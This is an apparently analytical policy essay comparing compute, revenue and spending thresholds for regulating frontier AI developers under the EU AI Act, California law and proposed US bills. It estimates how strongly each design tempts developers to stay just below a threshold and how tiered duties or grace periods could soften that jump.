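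The Commission can also put a model in the upper category when its training compute is below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, the size and quality of its training data, and the number of business customers and other users. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European and American thresholds, but the Commission could still put it in the upper category.

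These two powers make the threshold less of a notch than it appears. A developer that goes slightly over 10^25 operations with a mediocre model may win an exception from the upper duties, and those duties may still apply to an excellent model trained with slightly less compute. Staying below the threshold is most useful to a developer whose model would attract little attention, but such a developer also has the best chance of winning an exception if it goes over.

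### What the upper step costs

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Developers who follow it write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model and normally bring in outside evaluators.

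The Commission made its main cost estimates for the Act in 2021, before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models, so those estimates don't cover these duties. The $5 million a year assumed for California can also illustrate the cost here, though outside evaluations might make the European duties more expensive.

That sum is a larger share of the training cost at 10^25 operations than at 10^26. *Data on AI Models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, put the cost of training at the European threshold at tens of millions of dollars in 2025. Heim and Koessler estimated about $70 million for a run ten times as large, which implies only about $7 million at 10^25. Each year, the duties cost perhaps a sixth of the price of the training run on the higher estimate and most of it on the lower one.

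Developers already covered by the American state laws can reuse much of their safety framework in Europe, so complying with the EU duties above 10^25 operations costs them less. A challenger with a model trained on between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has no duties under the state laws and must produce the framework for Europe alone.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with €20 million in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to 75% of that revenue. California's law sets no fine for a developer of that size.

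The Act phased in its duties by calendar date rather than as a developer grew. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A developer that first crosses 10^25 operations in 2027 gets only the two weeks allowed for notifying the Commission.

### From a handful of developers to a dozen

The Commission wrote in 2024 that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of them. The others came from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the French company Mistral, the American start-up Inflection, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu.

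Only two of the 33 models on Epoch's list had estimates above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, although other counts from that year put it above 10^26. Epoch gave no figure for eight of the 33 and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

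An April 2025 forecast, based mainly on Epoch AI's records, gave median estimates of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected faster growth above 10^26, from about 30 models at the start of 2027 to more than 200 at the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would mean roughly 120 by the end of 2028.

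In 2024 developers announced about two models above 10^25 a month. At that pace from June 2025, the total would reach 117 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast range. Reaching 165 by then would take about three a month. The pace seems to have picked up since. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

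The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest run would have passed 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. Growth may have slowed, but more likely developers now disclose too little for outsiders to estimate their training compute.

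### How much performance does a smaller run cost?

A developer chooses its training compute directly, whereas revenue depends on its customers. It can also stay below the threshold without losing much performance. The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

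- error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28
- training compute = 6 × N × D, approximately

The error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The first term, 1.69, cannot be reduced because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and data. If the developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and data, both terms are proportional to compute raised to the power of −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154.

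With 10% less compute, the reducible part of the error is therefore 1.6% larger (0.9^−0.154 = 1.016). Near 10^25 operations, the reducible part is only about 0.16 of a total error of 1.85, so the total rises by less than 0.2%. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the law in 2024 and found exponents that give a 1.9% increase in the reducible part.

The law covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and developers now also use a lot of compute in later stages. A slightly worse model could also lose customers to a slightly better one. But few users would notice a difference this small, and the smaller run costs less.

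This evidence suggests that a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a good reason to cut it by a tenth. That reason is stronger than the one a developer with $505 million in revenue has to turn away customers in California. The incentive weakens quickly as the planned run gets larger. The last column of the table shows how long a developer takes to get from 10^25 operations to each size if its runs grow fivefold a year.

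| Planned training compute | Cut needed to stay at 10^25 | Increase in the reducible error | Time to grow from 10^25 to this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 9% | 1.5% | 3 weeks |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50% | 11% | 5 months |
| 5 × 10^25 | 80% | 28% | 1 year |
| 10^26 | 90% | 42% | 17 months |

A developer that keeps pace with the leaders could postpone the duties by one model at most, because by the next year it would have to give up four-fifths of its planned compute to stay below the threshold. Many developers never have to decide whether to shrink a training run to avoid the duties, because each large run is often several times bigger than the last. If each run is five times as large as the one before, the chance that one of them exceeds the threshold by 10% or less is about one in 17.

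The threshold affects developers for longer if their compute grows slowly. A developer whose compute grows by 40% a year, perhaps because its budget hardly rises, needs about two years to get from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 operations. A company that makes a general-purpose model for one language or one industry could stay below 10^25 indefinitely, because it may never need more compute than that.

These slower developers are also the ones most likely to be near the threshold now. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 operations, with about twice that amount. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold. As the largest models move further above a fixed threshold, smaller and smaller companies face the decision. The $10 billion threshold for American banks has had the same problem since 2010, but inflation has lowered its real value by only about a third in that time.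 Fivefold annual growth in training compute lowers a compute threshold by four-fifths every year relative to the largest models.

The Act's drafters expected the threshold to change. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the recital, which calls 10^25 an initial threshold that "should be adjusted over time". Under the text in force since July 2026, published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to raise the figure, but it had made no commitment by April 2026, Bertuzzi reported. The July text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

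A developer that expects the threshold to rise soon has a reason to keep its next model just below 10^25 operations, because it might then avoid the duties for several years instead of one. A developer that can't tell when or how far the threshold will rise has less reason to plan around it.

### Have developers held back?

Epoch's list shows no sign that developers limit training compute to stay under the threshold, though the list is weak evidence. Six of its 33 models have estimated training compute just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations. All six come from challengers: two from Inflection and one each from Aramco, Huawei, Mistral and Zhipu. Cutting compute by a sixth or less would have kept any of these models at or below 10^25. Mistral, the only European company on the list, later trained a second model with about twice the threshold compute.

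But developers had announced all 33 models before the duties began in August 2025. Some had planned their training before lawmakers agreed on the threshold in December 2023. The list can therefore show only that challengers didn't avoid the threshold in advance.

Newer data from Epoch would allow only a poor test for bunching because the compute estimates are imprecise. Epoch considers them accurate to within a factor of three for records it labels "confident", ten for "likely" and 30 for "speculative". Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

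Suppose ten developers each stop at 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the duties. With errors of that size, estimates of their compute would typically range from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Several of the ten would appear to be above the threshold, and the cluster below it would be too spread out to recognise. The French tax returns showed a sharp drop at 50 employees because each firm reported an exact number. Epoch also counts mainly publicly known models that meet its notability criteria, and a model kept slightly below 10^25 is less likely to meet them as the leading models move further ahead.

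The Commission could run a much better test, because most developers of general-purpose models, including those below 10^25, have to record their training compute in technical documentation that the Commission can ask to see. The test might miss some open-source models, because their developers don't need this documentation below the threshold. Developers would also be reporting their own size, as French firms do, so the Commission would need to check some of the figures against data centre records.

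Avoidance of the threshold might not show up in training compute. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, gaining much of its ability with far less compute. Newer "reasoning" models also do more of their computing when they answer a question, which doesn't count towards the threshold. Developers have strong commercial reasons to use both methods, so it would be hard to tell how much the threshold encourages their use.

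Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule is clearer than California's law, and it lets a company customise a very large model heavily without itself taking on the duties that apply above 10^25 operations.

### Small firms and small mid-caps

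The Act uses company size elsewhere, mainly to help firms that make "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It originally gave this relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in yearly revenue or no more than €43 million in total assets. A firm that outgrew these limits lost all the relief at once.

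In 2025 the Commission defined a new category, the small mid-cap, for firms that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 employees. They must also have yearly revenue of no more than €150 million or total assets of no more than €129 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended much of the relief to these firms. According to its preamble, they tend to grow faster than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork, and the change is meant to smooth the transition from one category to the next.

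| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Priority access to an EU-run scheme for testing new systems under supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for most violations | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is lower | Same as SMEs | Whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of revenue, whichever is lower | Whichever is higher | Whichever is higher |
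| Simplified version of some quality-control procedures | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked companies | No | No |

The new category makes the notch in fines smaller and moves it to larger firms. Before the amendment, a firm's maximum fine for most violations rose tenfold, from €1.5 million to €15 million, if it lost SME status with revenue of €50 million. Now the maximum rises gradually with revenue, to €4.5 million at €150 million, and then slightly more than triples to €15 million when the firm outgrows the new category. For banned uses of AI, the full jump still occurs at the SME limit.

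A firm needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so a laboratory with 600 employees, €100 million in revenue and €2 billion in the bank would be a small mid-cap. Splitting a company is less useful for getting under the limits, because the EU's definition of an SME adds in the staff and finances of any company that controls the firm or that the firm controls. If one company holds between 25% and 50% of another, the definition counts a proportionate share of the other's staff and finances. The American state laws give no such percentages.

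It will be years before anyone can measure whether the new category helps firms grow, because the same amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The relief also does little for smaller developers that train large models. Under the Act's preamble, SMEs should have simpler ways to comply with the rules on general-purpose models, but in 2026 the European Union did not change the articles that set the compute threshold and the duties above it. The lower limits on fines don't apply to violations of those articles either. A company with 200 employees that offers a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google.

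## Proposals for other triggers and for stepped AI duties

The thresholds now in force have gaps. California's revenue test does not cover well-funded laboratories without customers, and the EU's compute test does not account for company size. Legislators and researchers have proposed several alternatives, but each faces the same problems: developers may easily stay below the threshold, a dangerous developer may have little revenue, and heavy duties may apply to challengers too early.

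### What a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for AI developers into four types.

| Type | What it measures | Example | When a developer can know its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Staff or revenue | American employers with ten or fewer workers can skip some injury records | Before training |
| Cost-level | Training compute or money spent on a model | The EU's 10^25 operations | Before training, as an estimate |
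| Model-level | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | A limit on lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact-level | Number of users or business customers | The EU's stricter rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

They advise lawmakers to choose the type that matches the law's purpose. Revenue or head count suits a law meant to encourage start-ups, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. California's law is meant to prevent catastrophes, and only its exemption is about start-ups, which explains much of the trouble with its revenue test. Bommasani and colleagues think general measures of company size are usually undesirable for AI. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look fairly small by head count.

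Test results come closest to measuring danger, but they arrive too late for rules about how to train a model. A threshold based on them could also be the easiest to avoid. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) points out that such a threshold gives developers a reason not to investigate what their models can do. A threshold based on the number of users would cover a popular free model whatever its developer earns, but it would miss a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The developer of a model that anyone can download may also not know how many people use it.

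Outsiders also need to be able to check the measure. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

### Research spending instead of revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample clause applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending means the law can cover a company without waiting for the year to end, but it relies on budgets that outsiders rarely see.

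They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that uses more compute on each answer. It beat many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by the bill California was then considering. Compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include the operations that generate synthetic training data, or those from a training run that failed and had to restart. States may decide differently, and developers can use the ambiguities to stay just below the threshold.

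A developer might create risks that don't come from any single model, such as by guarding a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or by failing to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators to revise a spending threshold less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

A spending threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, and a high one would spare small companies. But it may be cheaper to stay below than a revenue threshold. A sensible developer adds to its research budget until the last dollar brings back only about a dollar, so it loses almost nothing by giving up the last few million. Suppose the payoff from research grows with the square root of spending. If a developer would like to spend A but stops at a threshold T, its yearly loss is:

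(√A − √T)²

A developer that would like to spend $1.1 billion loses $2.4 million by stopping at $1 billion. If the duties cost $5 million a year, as assumed for California, any developer that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and about $1.15 billion gains by stopping at $1 billion. The width of that range is about 15% of the threshold, compared with the 2% estimated for California's revenue test. A developer that doubles its spending every year still passes through the range in about ten weeks. A challenger that can't raise as much money as it could use well would lose more by cutting back, which narrows the range.

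Companies might find it even easier to relabel costs. The same engineers and chips often work on both the next model and the current product, and someone has to decide how much of each counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a different tactic, where a company splits its research among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such schemes would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That is convincing for subsidiaries, but it is much harder to challenge how a company divides its own payroll.

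Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the leaders. They think the leaders would still need separate rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue for compute thresholds in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argue that the special risks come from the models themselves, whose developers vary widely. They accept that a model can do more if it computes for longer before answering. But when two models use the same amount of compute per answer, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. Models also differ so much in compute that most developers can easily tell which side of a threshold they are on.

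Arnold and Bernardo would combine compute with other measures, preferably tests of what a model can do. If a compute threshold determines who must run the tests, a developer can't avoid heavier duties by not testing its model. A small developer that crossed the threshold would at first only have to run the tests, and would take on heavier duties only if they showed its model to be dangerous. Combining the two measures seems better than using either alone, although it would still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute.

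### Valuation and capital raised

Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot measure, would have set up a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies. A company had to meet at least two of six tests of scale:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
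- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training compute above 10^26 operations
- more than 500 staff working on AI

It also had to do substantial AI research in California and control a system above a level of capability that the commission would set.

A company would satisfy the scale requirement by meeting any two of the six tests, which a serious challenger would find hard to avoid. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors would meet the test for capital, and could meet a second by training one large model, even if it had sold nothing. Because the total it had raised could never fall, it would still meet the capital test if it later shrank.

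The location requirement was much easier to avoid. A company could do most of its research in another state and employ no more than 99 people on frontier AI in California. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, noted that companies might change their research or investment plans in response.

The measure could also have burdened challengers early, because investment and a high valuation often come years before revenue. Covered companies would have needed to have a plan to prevent harm certified every year, and the commission could have delayed increases in their systems' capabilities. Such delays might hurt a challenger far more than paperwork would.

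Oldham filed the proposal on 1 December 2025 and amended it on 5 January 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, the state cleared it on 5 February to gather the 546,651 valid signatures it needed. On 26 February, California's elections office announced in Hackeling's *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (2026) that Oldham had withdrawn it.

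### Three tiers in Congress

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combines compute, revenue and research spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that they developed it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from that larger one.

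A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets out the tiers. The last column adds the main duties that BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists for the upper two tiers.

| Tier | Size, counting affiliates, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at any time | Lighter duties than the tiers above |
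| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, reports before releasing models |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations |

Most challengers that train frontier models would reach the middle tier much sooner than under California's law, because $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year. The top tier, with its more intrusive assessments, would apply only to companies that are already very large.

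The revenue requirement, however, keeps a laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and sells nothing in the lowest tier unless an affiliate has revenue. It also creates a notch for a laboratory starting to sell. Suppose the middle tier's duties cost $5 million a year and each dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit. A laboratory would then come out ahead by avoiding the duties if that meant giving up less than $10 million of sales a year, or $30 million over three years. The notch therefore affects laboratories with three-year sales of $50 million to $80 million. A laboratory with a successful product would pass through that range within months, but one that cares mainly about research might postpone its first product. Dropping the revenue requirement from the middle tier would solve both problems, and the $1 billion spending test would still keep small companies out.

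Under the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office, spending counts toward the threshold whether a company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, which prevents some accounting tricks. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, so extra safety testing could push a developer over the threshold. Excluding this spending would remove that disincentive but would tempt developers to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

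LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill by September beyond its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Anthropic confidentially circulated a rival draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That could remove much of the effect of the states' $500 million threshold, so a developer's duties would depend mainly on the federal definition. Critics objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would make it harder to block a dangerous model. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part on state laws, whose wording it called "not precise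 enough".

### California's plans to replace its own threshold

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) announced recommendations from a state agency and a group of outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

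A standard that applies to everyone has no threshold for companies to stay below, and it covers a laboratory without revenue. But if "all AI companies" included a start-up with five employees, the fixed cost of independent testing could ruin it. The burden on small companies would depend largely on how much the baseline requirements varied with the danger of what a company builds.

The first bill to follow the recommendations, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), is narrower. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. It would keep two tiers but change both thresholds. The compute threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that supports the bill. The upper tier would consist of developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards,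 Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Bauer-Kahan's office.

Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. State-assigned evaluators would also work inside companies in the upper tier.

AB 1 would close the gap for laboratories with money but little revenue. A laboratory that had trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and spent $300 million a year on research would be in the upper tier even if it had no customers.

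One reasonable objection to the lower compute threshold is that it would cover start-ups, since some, such as Inflection, have already trained models that large. But the strongest duties depend on spending, so a start-up with a $40 million budget would owe only the lighter ones. The lower threshold would also make it more urgent to settle how the law treats fine-tuned models, because many more models exceed 10^25 than 10^26.

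The spending threshold itself could do more to hold back challengers. If the upper tier's duties cost $5 million a year, the square-root formula implies that a developer planning to spend between $100 million and $150 million would do better to stop at $100 million. A developer that doubles its spending every year would pass through that range in seven months, while one that increases its spending by 20% a year would take more than two years. Evaluators inside the company could raise the cost of the duties and widen the range. Raising the threshold to $500 million would reduce the range from 50% of the threshold to 21%, while still covering the best-funded laboratories that have no revenue.

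Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bill favours the largest laboratories, and replies that it meaningfully restricts only them. This rebuts the criticism for companies that spend far less than $100 million, but not for those just above that amount.

A companion bill, SB 27, introduced the same day, would rank developers against each other instead of using a fixed threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and limits the share of their computing power they can devote to self-improving AI. Such a rule would not spread to smaller companies as the technology advances. But a developer in sixth place has a reason not to overtake the fifth, and can't predict whether the rule will cover it without knowing its rivals' progress. The rule would also miss any dangerous laboratory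 outside the top five.

Both bills still have to pass the legislature.

### Ways to soften the jump

Some proposals let the definition of a covered model change over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by two-thirds each year, the effective threshold would have fallen to 10^25 after about two years, and the law would have covered smaller developers without a new vote. The final version dropped the performance test and let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. It also had a minimum training cost, which would have exempted models that had become cheap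 to train.

An agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can, but companies may find its decisions hard to predict. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviews on a fixed schedule and a clause stating which kinds of model the law is meant to cover, so that an agency can't gradually extend it to ordinary chatbots. Regular reviews would also discourage developers from planning around a particular threshold. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says regulators could adjust that bill's thresholds by rule.

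Multi-year tests can delay duties or make them harder to avoid, depending on how they combine the years. France's five-year rule restarts the count whenever a firm falls below the threshold for a year. The FRONTIER Act instead adds up three years of spending, so a developer that spends $500 million, then $50 million, then $500 million has still passed $1 billion. Under this test, fast-growing developers can reach a higher level of annual spending before they pass the threshold. A developer with steady spending reaches $1 billion at about $333 million a year, while one that doubles its spending every year reaches it only when its latest year's spending is about $570 million.

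A fixed grace period gives every company the same time to prepare. The California ballot proposal gave companies 90 days if a revised capability threshold newly covered them. That is long enough to write a plan but perhaps too short to hire specialists. Longer grace periods favour the fastest-growing firms, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank.

Arnold and Bernardo also recommend several tiers, in which smaller companies would have to do some reporting but not the same evaluations as larger ones. Duties with a small fixed cost suit the lowest step best. Incident reporting is a good candidate because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a company pays for a report only when something has gone wrong. Banks bunch below $100 billion, where most of their new duties begin, which suggests saving some of the expensive duties for later steps. The EU's small mid-cap category applies a similar idea.

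Governments can also lower the cost of the duties themselves. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a single efficient reporting system and a focus on information that companies already produce for their own use. The ballot proposal would have tied registration fees to a company's revenue in California and capped most yearly charges at 0.5% of that revenue, so a company with $10 million in Californian revenue would have paid at most $50,000 a year in those charges. Cheaper audits help only if they remain thorough, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objects that under Anthropic's draft, unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

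### One developer under three designs

Suppose a developer spends $50 million on AI research in 2027 and doubles its spending every year. Its duties in any year depend on its spending the year before. The table compares three designs:

- **Single threshold:** all duties begin above $500 million.
- **Grace period:** the threshold is the same, but the duties begin two years later.
- **Three steps:** incident reports begin above $100 million, a safety framework above $500 million and outside audits above $2.5 billion.

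| Year | Spending that year | Single threshold | Two-year grace period | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $200 million | None | None | None |
| 2030 | $400 million | None | None | Incident reports |
| 2031 | $800 million | None | None | Incident reports |
| 2032 | $1.6 billion | All duties | None | Incident reports and framework |
| 2033 | $3.2 billion | All duties | None | Incident reports and framework |
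| 2034 | $6.4 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

With the two-year grace period, the developer's spending is almost 13 times the threshold in the year its duties begin. A developer that spends $400 million in 2027 and increases its spending by 10% a year gets the same grace period, but its spending is only 1.4 times the threshold when its duties begin in 2033.

The steps and the grace period both delay audits until 2034, but under the steps the state receives incident reports four years earlier and the developer has a framework two years earlier. If the reports cost $500,000 a year, the framework $1.5 million and the audits $3 million, the developer would pay $5 million by the end of 2033 under the steps, $10 million under the single threshold and nothing under the grace period.

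The steps also change which developers have a reason to limit their spending. By the square-root formula, the single threshold affects developers that would otherwise spend $500 million to $605 million. Three steps narrow that range to between $500 million and $556 million, but add ranges from $100 million to $115 million and from $2.5 billion to about $2.7 billion. More developers end up near a threshold, but each has less to gain by staying below it.

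Lawmakers could improve the grace period by ending it early for companies that grow very large, as Congress did for newly listed companies. If it ended once yearly spending passed $1 billion, the doubling developer would have to meet every duty from 2033, a year sooner, and the slower one would keep its full two years. This would create another notch at $1 billion, but a small one, because a developer that crossed it would lose at most the rest of its two years.
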